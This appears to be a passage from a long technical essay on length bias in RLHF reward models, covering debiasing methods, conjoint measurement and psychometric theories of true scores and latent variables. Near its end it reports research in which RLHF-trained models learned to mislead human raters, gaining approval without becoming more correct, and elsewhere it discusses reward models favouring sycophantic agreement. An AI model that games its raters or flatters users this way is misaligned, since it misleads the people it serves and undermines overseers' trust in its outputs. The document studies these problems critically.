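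Kim and colleagues test for length bias using pairs in which the reward model scores A above B. They cut A to B's length and check whether B now scores higher. If the ranking reverses in more than half of such comparisons, they classify the pair as biased. About 47% of the pairs met this standard, though the researchers had selected pairs in which a length bias was likely to show. They then trained the reward model to score B above the shortened A.

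No rater had compared those two answers. The new label comes from a rule that Kim and colleagues set out in a table. If the winning answer is longer and its content is no better, they attribute the win to length bias. This normative assumption is clear and plausible. The rule also requires rewrites that keep the content intact, which is easy if A is padded and hard if its extra 250 words are examples. Kim and colleagues used a trained classifier to check that the meaning survived, but they say their method "assumes a clean separation between content and length".

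The training weakened the preference for length. On pairs where visitors to Chatbot Arena had preferred a much shorter answer, one reward model's accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model had stopped favouring the wrong answer but had not learned to recognise the right one. The policy trained on its scores raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19% to 37%, and its answers became almost half as long. Its ordinary win rate, which doesn't adjust for length, rose only from 28% to 33%, so most of the apparent gain depends on accepting a length correction in the evaluation as well.

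### Are "reward-relevant" factors good ones?

All these methods require someone to name length as the suspected bias. Some newer ones are meant to find biases automatically. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and uses only the causal part to compute the score. A second predictor predicts the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part whatever makes those predictions accurate. A penalty also keeps the causal part from holding more information than it needs.

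This training objective defines "causal" as useful for predicting the raters' choices. If raters pick A partly because it is long, then length helps predict their choices and belongs in the causal part. That correctly describes the raters, but it doesn't show that length makes an answer better.

The method works better in experiments than this argument implies. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones, so that the phrase predicted the labels. An ordinary reward model trained on this data lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on the matching tests, while theirs lost 1.7. An older method that limits information without dividing it into two parts lost 4.0, so the limit probably accounts for much of the protection. But the researchers knew the phrase was spurious because they had added it, whereas nobody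 knows whether the raters' own preference for longer answers is spurious.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) is more explicit about its assumptions. It proves that, given data from several raters and some technical conditions, a model can recover "bias-free" factors even without a proxy for the spurious ones. One version of the theorem assumes that every rater's reward depends on all the bias-free factors and that no spurious factor influences every rater.

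In effect, this treats quality as whatever all the raters care about. It would work well for a quirk that only some of them have, such as a fondness for exclamation marks. But if every rater gives even a little credit for length, the requirement fails, and the method can't distinguish length from quality. The method also fails if a single expert has no use for A's examples, because the examples then can't be a bias-free factor, however much they help everyone else.

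Developers can also ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does this for choices between paths, where someone might say they prefer one because it avoids collisions. The method splits the reward into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder, and trains the model to explain the choice by the reason. The reasons add information that the labels lack. If a rater says she chose A for its examples, a developer has some grounds for crediting the examples rather than the word count.

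People still give their reasons under the same conditions in which they make their choices. The rater with forty pairs left might say that A is "more thorough", which could refer to its examples or just its length. Armstrong and Mindermann considered relying on people's own judgements of when they are being rational, but objected that these judgements can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. The same objection applies to raters' reasons.

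## Is the bias a separate part of the score at all?

In every division of the 0.8 trend considered so far, the score was still a sum of a length term and a quality term. But length and quality may not combine by addition. If they don't, no division of the 0.8 is correct, and a 400-word answer has no single number that is its "length bias".

### What the sum commits a developer to

Taken literally, r(x) = r∗(x) + b(c(x)) fits any reward model, because we can choose any b and call the remainder r∗. The equation is a substantive claim only if quality can stay the same while length changes, so that a 150-word answer and a 400-word answer can have equally good content. It then means that the extra 250 words add the same amount to the score whether the answer is good or bad, and whether the user asked for a tutorial or a phone number.

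"The same amount" is measured in log-odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, the margin is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance that a rater picks the longer answer. A length bonus of 0.8 therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, whatever they were before. If the longer answer would win 50% of comparisons on quality alone, the bonus raises that to 69%. It raises 12% to 23%, and 88% to 94%.

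Those gains are 19, 11 and 6 percentage points, so length seems to matter most when the answers are evenly matched. But the effects still add exactly on the log-odds scale, so unequal percentage gains alone don't refute the sum. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper on why repeated statements seem truer, makes the general point that two factors can add on one scale and interact on another.

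### When does a sum exist?

In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out when a ranking can be represented as a sum on some scale. Their problem came from psychology. According to *Fundamental Measurement*, Campbell had argued in 1920 that perfect measurement needs a physical process of addition. Weight has such a process, since two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as both did separately, but opinions can't be physically combined. Luce and Tukey showed that an ordering of combinations can replace physical addition. If we know only which combinations of quality and length rank above which others, we can sometimes prove that there are numbers for quality and length whose sums reproduce the ranking.

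This theory is called additive conjoint measurement. Perline, Wright and Wainer state its question in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*: "can interaction be removed by a monotonic rescaling of the dependent variable?" A monotonic rescaling can stretch or squeeze the scale but never changes the order of the values. Two conditions are necessary for a rescaling to remove the interaction.

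**Independence.** If the longer answer ranks higher at one level of content, it must rank higher at every level, and richer content must likewise rank higher at every length. Take four answers to the same prompt:

| Score | 150 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Thin content | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Rich content | 1.5 | 2.1 |

These scores pass. They are not yet a sum of a length part and a content part, because length adds 0.8 in the first row and 0.6 in the second. But if we renumber the four cells 0, 1, 2 and 3, keeping their order, length adds 1 in both rows and content adds 2 in both columns. If the bottom row were reversed, no renumbering that kept the order would work.

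**Double cancellation.** This condition needs three levels of each factor. The numbers below are ranks, from the lowest-scoring answer (1) to the highest (9):

| Rank | 50 words | 150 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin content | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Fair content | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Rich content | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Independence holds, since the ranks rise along every row and down every column, but no scale can turn this ordering into a sum of a length part and a content part. Thin content at 150 words outranks fair content at 50, so in a sum, going from 50 to 150 words would have to add more than going from thin to fair. Fair content at 400 words outranks rich content at 150, so going from 150 to 400 words would have to add more than going from fair to rich. Together, these mean that going from 50 to 400 words would add more than going from thin to rich, and thin content at 400 words would outrank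 rich content at 50. But in the table the thin answer has rank 5 and the rich answer has rank 6, where a higher number means a higher score.

Perline and colleagues point out that scores can pass both tests and still not be additive. Debiasing also requires more than conjoint measurement does. Luce and Tukey allow any scale that preserves the order, but a developer who subtracts b from a reward needs the scores to be additive on the log-odds scale.

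Raters are also inconsistent, but the two conditions assume an exact ordering. Perline and colleagues allow for inconsistency by using the Rasch model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry in which a person's log-odds of passing a test item equal the person's ability plus the item's easiness. They fitted it to nine yes-or-no facts about 490 convicts, taken from an instrument that the US parole board used. The overall fit looked good, but when they grouped people by total score and checked whether each item stayed equally easy across groups, six of the nine items failed. Similarly, a sum may predict the labels well overall even if the length bonus changes with the prompt or the quality of the answer.

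### A product can become a sum, but a reversal can't

Suppose length multiplies the value of the content. Thin content is worth 1, rich content is worth 2, and lengthening a response from 150 to 400 words multiplies either value by 1.5.

| | 150 words | 400 words | Gain | Gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin content | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Rich content | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 |

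On the original scale, length adds twice as much to the rich answer's score as to the other's, but after we take logarithms it adds the same amount to both. Luce and Narens (1983) note that for physical quantities the logarithmic version is just as satisfactory as the product, and that we use the product only by convention.

Taking logarithms doesn't work so easily for reward models, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all four scores changes no prediction, but it changes the gains in logarithms to 0.04 and 0.08. The developer would first have to find a meaningful zero. Even then, the logged scores would predict different choices from the original scores, because the formula treats differences between the original scores as log-odds.

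No change of scale helps if length raises the score on one prompt and lowers it on another. Say a beginner and an expert ask about the same subject, and the content is equally good throughout:

| Prompt | 150 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm new to this, please explain" | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| "Remind me in one paragraph" | 1.9 | 1.1 |

If the score were a sum, b(400) − b(150) would have to be positive for the beginner and negative for the expert, which is a contradiction. Stretching the scale doesn't remove it, because the order within each row stays the same. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states the general rule that some rescaling can always remove an interaction when the lines on its graph don't cross, but not when the interaction reverses the order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives an example from genetics,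 in which a genetic factor increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another, whatever the scale.

A developer can repair the formula by giving every prompt its own length curve, b(length, prompt). But pooling answers to many prompts, as Huang and colleagues do, then estimates only an average of these curves. In the table, the gains of +0.6 and −0.8 average −0.1, which describes neither user. The term b is also harder to call a bias, because part of it is now the reward model's correct response to a request for one paragraph.

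### Does every question need the same correction?

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model along these lines. Like ODIN, it has one output for quality and one for length. But where ODIN discards the length output, Bu and colleagues add it back, multiplied by a weight that a third output computes from the prompt alone:

score = quality + weight(prompt) × length score.

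They argue that some questions are "length-sensitive", such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, because people tend to want a fuller answer. Others are "length-neutral", such as what makes garlic spicy, because people want only the fact. They trained and tested their method on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. They compared it with two methods that treat every prompt alike: ODIN, and one that rebalances the training data so that longer answers win as often as shorter ones at each difference in length.

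| Method | Accuracy | Score–length correlation | Failure rate, length-neutral | Failure rate, length-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 0.622 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Balanced data | 0.591 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| ODIN | 0.579 | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 0.632 | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Bu and colleagues conclude that uniform debiasing over-corrects, because it removes the influence of length even where raters have good reason to want it. The jump in failures from 0.19 to about 0.45 seems to show this clearly.

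This result shows less than it seems to because of how the pairs were sorted. A pair counts as length-neutral if the rater preferred the shorter answer and as length-sensitive otherwise, regardless of the question. If two raters disagree about the same pair, it falls into both groups. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would have a failure rate near 0 on the length-sensitive group and near 1 on the length-neutral group, while a coin toss would fail half the time on both. Any method that reduces the model's preference for longer answers must therefore shift failures from the length-neutral group to the length-sensitive group, whether or not the questions called for long answers.

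Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, split their test data in the same way and saw the same shift, but considered it a success. On one base model, their debiasing method (FiMi-RM) lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% where raters had preferred the longer answer, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues say that the model now relies less on a shortcut. They treat the raters' preference for long answers as largely a mistake, while Bu and colleagues take it as largely legitimate. These results can't show which view is right, because they are sorted by the raters' own choices.

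The overall accuracies in Bu and colleagues' experiment are better evidence because they don't depend on the sorting. Weighting length by prompt beat both uniform methods on WebGPT, on two other datasets and with two other base models, usually by two to five points. Its advantage over the plain reward model is much less certain. The prompt-weighted model scored one point higher on WebGPT and nearly two points higher on a set of dialogues, but it scored lower on programming questions (0.591 to 0.607) and slightly lower with both of the other base models. Accuracy again means only agreement with the raters' labels.

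Bu and colleagues also took answers from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. For each forum they lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. They compared this change with the correlation between length and human ratings in the same forum. The correlation differed between forums, and the prompt-weighted model followed the human pattern more closely than the plain model or ODIN did. This test avoids the circularity because it groups answers by topic, not by which answer won. The result supports a length effect that varies in strength with the question, though length may also correlate with ratings in some forums because the longer answers there are better.

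### Is the extra information part of the bias?

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide what a judge responds to into two parts to tell padding from useful content. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measure it by the answer's conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

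In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote different kinds of answers and judged each against its own ordinary answer, so 50% means a tie. The ordinary answer pasted three times, which tripled its length without adding information, lost more often than it won. So did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Detailed answers won 65.8% of the time and concise ones 16.0%. If this is typical, judges reward length mostly because longer answers usually contain more information, and a correction that subtracts everything associated with length also subtracts the credit for that information.

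Hu and colleagues therefore object to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. They compared it with the votes of human participants:

| Answers from GPT-4 | Human win rate | Uncorrected judge | Length-controlled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Prompted for detail, relevance and logic | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The correction moves the judge further from the human votes in every row, by a wide margin for concise answers. Hu and colleagues call this a flaw in the metric. But the length-controlled rate is meant to estimate the verdict at equal length, not to predict those votes, and the people in the first column saw answers of very different lengths. The table shows that they strongly preferred the fuller answers. Whether 35.2% is an over-correction depends on whether that preference was justified.

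To correct for length, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer from the same band of lengths, such as 200 to 400 words. Human and GPT-4 win rates then differ by about one percentage point or less. Concise answers still win only 29.6% of human votes, so longer competing answers explain only part of their poor result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing a reference to a set length may change its quality.

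Hu and colleagues reject the usual division into quality and length, but they assume another sum, in which quality is proportional to desirability plus information mass. Their experiments don't test this sum, because they changed desirability while holding information roughly constant, then changed information without asking for anything undesirable. A test would need to vary both together, including detailed and concise toxic answers. The sum may not hold for toxic answers. Hu and colleagues say that information raises the win rate when desirability doesn't count against it, which sounds like an interaction. For example, more detail improves a correct explanation but probably makes an insult worse.

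### Can developers remove a bias and leave the rest intact?

If a bias is a separate part of the score, we should be able to remove it without damaging anything else. Fein and colleagues tried this inside their five reward models. For length, they averaged a model's internal state over long correct answers (about 477 words) and over short correct answers (about 171 words), then took the difference. This gives a direction p in the model's internal space that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed the part of each answer's internal state h that lay along p.

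When the last layer of the reward model is linear, with weights w, the effect on the score is easy to write down:

new score = old score − (p·h)(w·p).

Here p·h measures how far the answer lies along the verbosity direction, and w·p measures how much the last layer rewards that direction. This method still subtracts from the score, but the amount depends on the model's internal state instead of a word count, so two 400-word answers can lose different amounts.

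Three biases responded well to this treatment:

- **Length.** The gap between accuracy on long and short correct answers shrank, both in the old model that favoured verbose answers and in the newer, over-corrected ones that penalised them.
- **Uncertainty.** Before the change, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterwards the penalty was smaller. The models still preferred the direct answer on questions they had ranked correctly, and preferred the hedged one on questions they had got wrong.
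- **Position.** All five models favoured some places in a list of options over others. The treatment significantly reduced this in three of them.

Removing all three directions lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1% to 69.3%. So these biases behave roughly like separate parts of the score.

Even here, the bias doesn't separate cleanly from the rest of the score. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the models preferred high confidence when the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the model that had started out best. In that second model, the same directions had apparently carried useful information.

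To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The models agreed with wrong suggestions between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model, and with correct ones between 60% and almost 100% of the time. Removing a single direction couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other damage.

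The reversal in the table of the beginner and the expert suggests why. Agreement with the user should raise the score when the user is right and lower it when the user is wrong. A fixed penalty for agreement, whatever its size, gets one of these cases wrong, so the developer needs to know whether the user is right before deciding what to subtract.

Fein and colleagues put a newly found bias in the same group. Reward models score answers somewhat higher or lower when they resemble the writing of particular language models. The correlations average only about 0.1, though they reach 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues think this signal is mixed up with the content and varies by prompt, so a single global correction would probably not work.

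### The case for subtracting anyway

Fein and colleagues offer their method as a "first-order" correction that is worth using even if it leaves some of the problem in place, and they don't claim that any bias is strictly linear. This is the best defence of the additive assumption, and it has some mathematical support, since any smooth function of quality and length is close to a sum over a small enough range. In the product example, raising both quality and the length factor from 1 to 1.1 gives 1.21, while adding the two separate gains to the starting score of 1 gives 1.20. The approximation is poor for large differences. Raising quality to 2 and the length factor to 1.5 gives 3.0, while adding the gains gives only 2.5.

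Many of the alternatives are also sums, but more flexible. Bu and colleagues add quality to a weighted length score. Zhao and colleagues keep b(length) but don't assume it is linear. They train a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, then train the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with those predictions, alternating every eight steps. For answers shorter than about 100 tokens, the fitted curve rises almost in proportion to length. Beyond that it flattens and sometimes falls slightly. A fixed penalty per word based on the steep part would therefore penalize longer answers far too much. If the reward model in the running case had a similar curve, little of A's lead over B would be length bias, because even B is past the point where the curve flattens.

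The curve still describes a trend in the scores, and that trend partly reflects the information in longer answers. Zhao and colleagues concede that whether human preferences are entirely independent of length "remains a question worthy of further investigation", and note that people often favour more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

Their correction seems to help in practice. When they used it to relabel training pairs for a policy, the policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, while its average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174. The win rate is not adjusted for length, and it comes from a GPT-4 judge that tends to favour longer answers. Since the policy won more often with shorter answers, it probably improved in some way other than length that the judge rewards. With a second base model, the win rate rose by less than two percentage points.

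*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes local correction furthest. It prepares a separate linear edit to the reward model's last layer for each of several features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it measures which features influence the scores most and applies only the edits for those features. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. Part of the gain came from choosing the edits separately for each dataset. These results support linear subtraction as a tool but count against a single correction for all uses.

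The gains may overstate how well the edit works, because at least two of the three benchmarks consist of pairs in which style and quality conflict, and such pairs favor any method that gives style less weight. One reward model rose from 20% to 56% on such a test, from usually wrong to slightly better than chance. These pairs can't show how much the edit hurts accuracy when the answer with the richer style is also the better one.

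A local correction is also reliable only near the answers the developer used to estimate the bias, and training can move the policy away from them. The policy moves towards whatever the corrected reward scores highest, which may be a very different kind of answer (or, as a later section discusses, it may exploit some other feature instead). For example, a developer might fit the length bonus on answers of 150 to 400 words and find that the policy now answers in 40, a length at which nobody has checked whether the score is still the sum of a true reward and a length bonus.

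## Is a true reward like a true test score?

Psychologists have been splitting scores into a true part and an unwanted part for more than a century:

observed score = true score + error.

The idea of a true score came from marking student essays, a problem much like rating answers. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating "the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgment", and each critic's distance from that mean as an error. If we replace the critics with raters, their average judgement becomes the true reward. But if every competent critic favors long essays merely for their length, the average does too, and by Edgeworth's definition that bias isn't an error.

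### True by definition

Edgeworth borrowed his method from astronomy, where a planet has a position whether or not anyone measures it. Astronomers assume that small disturbances push their readings in every direction equally often, so the average of many readings should be close to the planet's position. But if the telescope is bent, every reading is off in the same direction, and so is the average.

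Lord and Novick (1968), in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, replaced the assumption with a definition. Write X for a person's score on a test and E(X) for its average over endless repetitions. Then

true score t = E(X), and error e = X − t.

So E(e) = E(X) − t = 0. The errors average zero no matter what the test measures or how badly it does so. Borsboom calls the resulting theory a tautology in his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*.

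Nobody can test a person endlessly, because people remember, learn and get tired. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment. Someone asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, brainwashes him so that he forgets the question, and repeats this many times. The share of favourable answers is his true score.

We can do the same with a rater who chooses between answers A and B, counting a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. Suppose she would pick A half the time for its content alone, but A is longer, and her taste for long answers adds 15 percentage points. Over many repetitions she picks A 65% of the time, so her true score is 0.65, including the 15 points. More generally, if an observed score is X = q + b + noise, where q is the score for content alone, b is a bias that is the same on every repetition, and the noise averages zero, then the true score is t = q +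 b. A rater can't have a constant bias relative to this kind of true score, because the true score includes that bias by definition.

Adding more raters doesn't help if they all share a taste for length. Averaging the judgments of a thousand raters would cancel out their lapses of attention and give a very precise estimate of 0.65. A reward model can still be biased relative to that average, but if the average is the true reward, the raters' shared taste for length is part of it.

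Measurement theorists separate reliability (whether a test gives consistent results) from validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models that judge answers, placing random errors under reliability and systematic errors, or biases, under validity.

Borsboom gives an example of a test that has true scores but measures nothing of interest. It asks whether you would like to be a military leader, gives you a simple arithmetic problem, and asks whether you are over six feet tall. The examiner then multiplies your total by the number of letters in your name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and the scores would probably be highly reliable. A rater who always picked the answer with more words would also be perfectly reliable.

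### A true score that a test can miss

People often use "true score" to mean a fact about the person that the test is meant to measure. Lord and Novick call this the platonic true score, and it can differ from the person's average score over repeated testing.

Suppose a medical test detects an illness in 90% of the people who have it, but also gives a positive result for 20% of healthy people. Record illness as 1 and health as 0, and record positive and negative results the same way:

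| Patient | Actual state | Expected result | Average error against the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Healthy | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The ill patient's classical true score is 0.9, but she isn't 90% ill. Borsboom makes the same point with Alzheimer's disease, which a patient either has or doesn't have, even though doctors at the time could confirm it only by autopsy.

If we measure errors against the actual state, they no longer average zero, and they depend on the state. Lord and Novick's definitions rule out both. *A Congeneric Model for Platonic True Scores* (Joreskog, Linn and Werts, 1971) presented a model with two-valued true scores that restores the usual properties of the errors. In the medical example, we can do this by writing the expected result as 0.2 + 0.7 × state and counting only departures from that value as errors. The 0.2 and the 0.7 then describe the test's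 faults. We can estimate them most directly by testing people whose state we already know.

In exams, lucky guesses create the same gap. A student who knows nothing and guesses on every four-option question has an expected score of 25%. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, notes that one common model of exam answers allows for such guesses. Simpler models seem to define the true score as knowing the answer rather than getting it right.

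The claim that raters overrate answer A because it is long needs a platonic target, which their choices can miss as a medical test can miss an illness. The average of their labels can't be that target, but their settled view might be, or what is in fact better. Unfortunately, we have no check on an answer's quality comparable to an autopsy, which can show whether a patient had the illness. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that researchers usually validate AI judges by checking that they agree with people, which proves little if the people's judgements aren't valid.

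Sometimes it isn't clear what the AI judges are judging. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that had AI judges rate the fluency of summaries from the same benchmark. One paper used the benchmark's definition of fluency but added irrelevant material, another used its own definition, and the third gave none.

### What counts as a repetition?

Even the classical true score is less definite than it looks. Borsboom asks what is supposed to change between Mr Brown's sessions. If nothing changes, nothing explains why his answers vary. If everything can change, he might be answering under water or while playing tennis, and even a change in his character would count as random error. If only some things change, someone has to choose which ones.

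This choice can matter a lot for a reward model. Imagine a rater who picks the longer answer 70% of the time when she sees it first and 50% of the time when she sees it second. The last column shows how much training would multiply the odds of the longer answer, with β at 0.1 and a reward model that matches her choices exactly:

| What every repetition has in common | True score of the longer answer | Margin | Effect on the odds |
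|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer comes first | 70% | 0.85 | × 4,800 |
| The longer answer comes second | 50% | 0 | none |
| Nothing: each order is equally likely | 60% | 0.41 | × 58 |

If the order of the answers varies, it produces errors of ten points in either direction, which cancel out. If the longer answer always comes first, the true score is 70% and the order causes no error.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues built a theory around such choices. In 1957 Cronbach set out to write a handbook of measurement, and he expected the team to cover reliability in a few weeks because it seemed well understood. But the standard papers contradicted one another, and the team never got past that topic. They published their book on it in 1972.

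In generalizability theory, a facet is a condition of measurement, such as the order of the answers or the choice of rater. The investigator declares each facet either fixed, so that it stays the same in every repetition, or random, so that it can vary. The average over all the repetitions these choices allow is the universe score, which replaces the true score. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) showed that even with two facets there are several universe scores to choose from.

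Brennan explains that fixing a facet reduces error but narrows what the score means, so the 70% describes only choices in which the longer answer comes first. If a developer wants a reward that holds for either order but collects every label in the same order, the labels will look more reliable than they are. Brennan concludes that the investigator is "actively involved in deciding what shall be considered as error", often without realising it.

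A developer could treat length as a facet too. She would write the content of A at many lengths, do the same for B, collect choices between the versions, and average those choices. Length would then be a source of error because she had decided to average over it. This gives debiasing a clear meaning without requiring a hidden fact about quality, provided A's content can be preserved in 150 words.

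But her decision doesn't show that length is irrelevant to quality. Another developer could hold the two lengths fixed and average over many contents, and his universe score would measure the raters' preference for length.

### Does a hidden reward cause the choices?

The Bradley–Terry formula seems to offer something firmer than an average, because it starts from a hidden reward that generates the choices. Psychologists call a hidden quantity of this kind a latent variable, and intelligence is the usual example. In 2003 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, compared three ways of reading one:

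- **Operationalist:** the latent variable is only a summary of the observed scores, such as a weighted total.
- **Constructivist:** it is something researchers make up to organise their thinking, and it need not exist apart from the measurement. (On the constructivist view of r∗, by contrast, the asking or reflecting creates the rater's preference.)
- **Realist:** it exists whether or not anyone measures it.

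They argue that only the realist reading makes sense of how people use these models. On the operationalist reading, a different set of questions has a different latent variable, so two intelligence tests could never measure the same thing. Each batch of comparisons would likewise have its own reward. A developer could still check whether scores learned from one batch predict the next, but she couldn't say that both batches reflect the same r∗.

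The models also assume that the trait being measured causes the answers. A dominant person tends to agree with "I would make a good military leader" because she is dominant, and her dominance also affects her answers to many similar questions. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is a summary of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves someone's status. Borsboom (2006) similarly argues that answers "cause" a test total, so the total can't cause the answers. If the reward is only a summary of raters' choices, it can't explain those choices.

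Borsboom and colleagues argue mainly from the possibility of error. If a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence, and we accept that the ranking could be wrong, then "there must be something to be wrong about", namely where John and Jane really stand. Likewise, we can misestimate a quantity in the model only if it has a true value.

A constructivist can reply that a "true" model is just one that fits the data. Borsboom and colleagues answer that very different models can fit equally well. For example, a model with one latent variable and a model with two correlated ones can predict the same pattern of correlations. If "true" only means "fits", then assuming one model is the same as assuming the other, and a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one.

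This constructivist would also treat length biases of 0.8 and 0.4 as the same claim, because both fit the labels, even though they rank A and B differently.

A year later, in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), the same three researchers used realism to define validity. Under their definition, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By that standard, labels are valid measurements of r∗ only if r∗ exists and differences in it cause differences in the raters' choices.

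### Can a developer do without the hidden cause?

Some psychologists object to this. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) defends latent variables and criticizes an award-winning personality psychologist for comparing them to the Easter bunny.

The sceptics have a point, because a model's assumption that something exists is no evidence that it does. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated each toss as an answer to a test question. The results perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry, although nobody has an underlying ability to toss heads.

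A latent variable can also be real without being the one we meant to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the "capabilities" that existing methods extract from language models' benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. A reward extracted from labels could similarly be, at least partly, a proxy for response length.

The argument from mistakes also shows only that a developer needs a target, not that the target must be a hidden cause. For the rater who picks the longer answer 60% of the time, averaged over both orders, a developer with twenty labels might estimate 75%. That estimate would be wrong even if nothing in the rater's head corresponds to the 60%. Someone who thinks of the reward as a well-defined average can therefore still talk about error. She can also call length a bias once she has chosen to average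 over it, but she can't justify that choice by saying that length is a bias.

It is also unclear whose choices r∗ would cause. Borsboom and colleagues argue that differences in intelligence between people can explain differences in their scores, but that this doesn't mean intelligence caused any of Einstein's answers. Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it acts within individual people. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions that latent variable models need.

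For A and B, a predicted 65% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A. It could also mean that 65% of raters would always pick A and the rest would always pick B. If each rater labels the pair only once, the labels can't distinguish these cases. In the second case the fitted margin is still 0.6, but no rater has a margin of 0.6 that could cause her choice.

Psychologists can make progress without settling all this. In 1955 Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed testing a measure of something unobservable against a network of expectations about it. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) recommends this approach to economists who use AI to measure things like trust. A good measure of trust should vary with the things that theory links to trust, and should not simply reproduce people's income. This kind of evidence is called construct validity.

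We could check a reward model in similar ways. For example, its scores should go up when an answer becomes more accurate, and they shouldn't just track the word count. But the second check is only as good as our theory of how much scores should correlate with length.

Dell and Rambachan add that a researcher can learn how an AI measure errs, however biased it is, by checking a suitable sample of cases against an explicit criterion. This is like checking the medical test on patients whose condition is already known. To do the same for A and B, a developer would first need a criterion that determines how much A's extra examples are worth.

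## Is there a real preference beneath the raters' mistakes?

A realist thinks such a criterion exists, whether or not anybody has written it down, and that raters can get it wrong. It might be the quality of the answers themselves, if that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It might be the rater's own settled preference, if she has one that haste and habit distort. Or it might be what she would prefer if she knew all the facts and reasoned well. "Length bias" means something different in each case, and A and B can rank differently under the three standards.

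### Quality that doesn't depend on opinion

The idea that a real preference lies beneath the raters' mistakes is easiest to believe about arithmetic. If a language model adds 17 and 25 and gets 43, the answer is wrong no matter how many raters approve of it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that raters can be badly wrong about facts of this kind. In question answering and programming, training on a learned reward raised people's approval of a model's output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the output more correct. The remaining mistakes were harder to spot. Raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs, and from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, in one of two question-answering setups. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, the output did become more correct.

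*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives two conditions that a realist's facts should meet. They must hold whether or not we believe in them or have good reason to (independence), and they must be able to affect what we perceive, think and do (feedback). The fact that a program is faulty meets both conditions. The program fails on certain inputs even if every rater has approved it, and sooner or later a user will see it fail.

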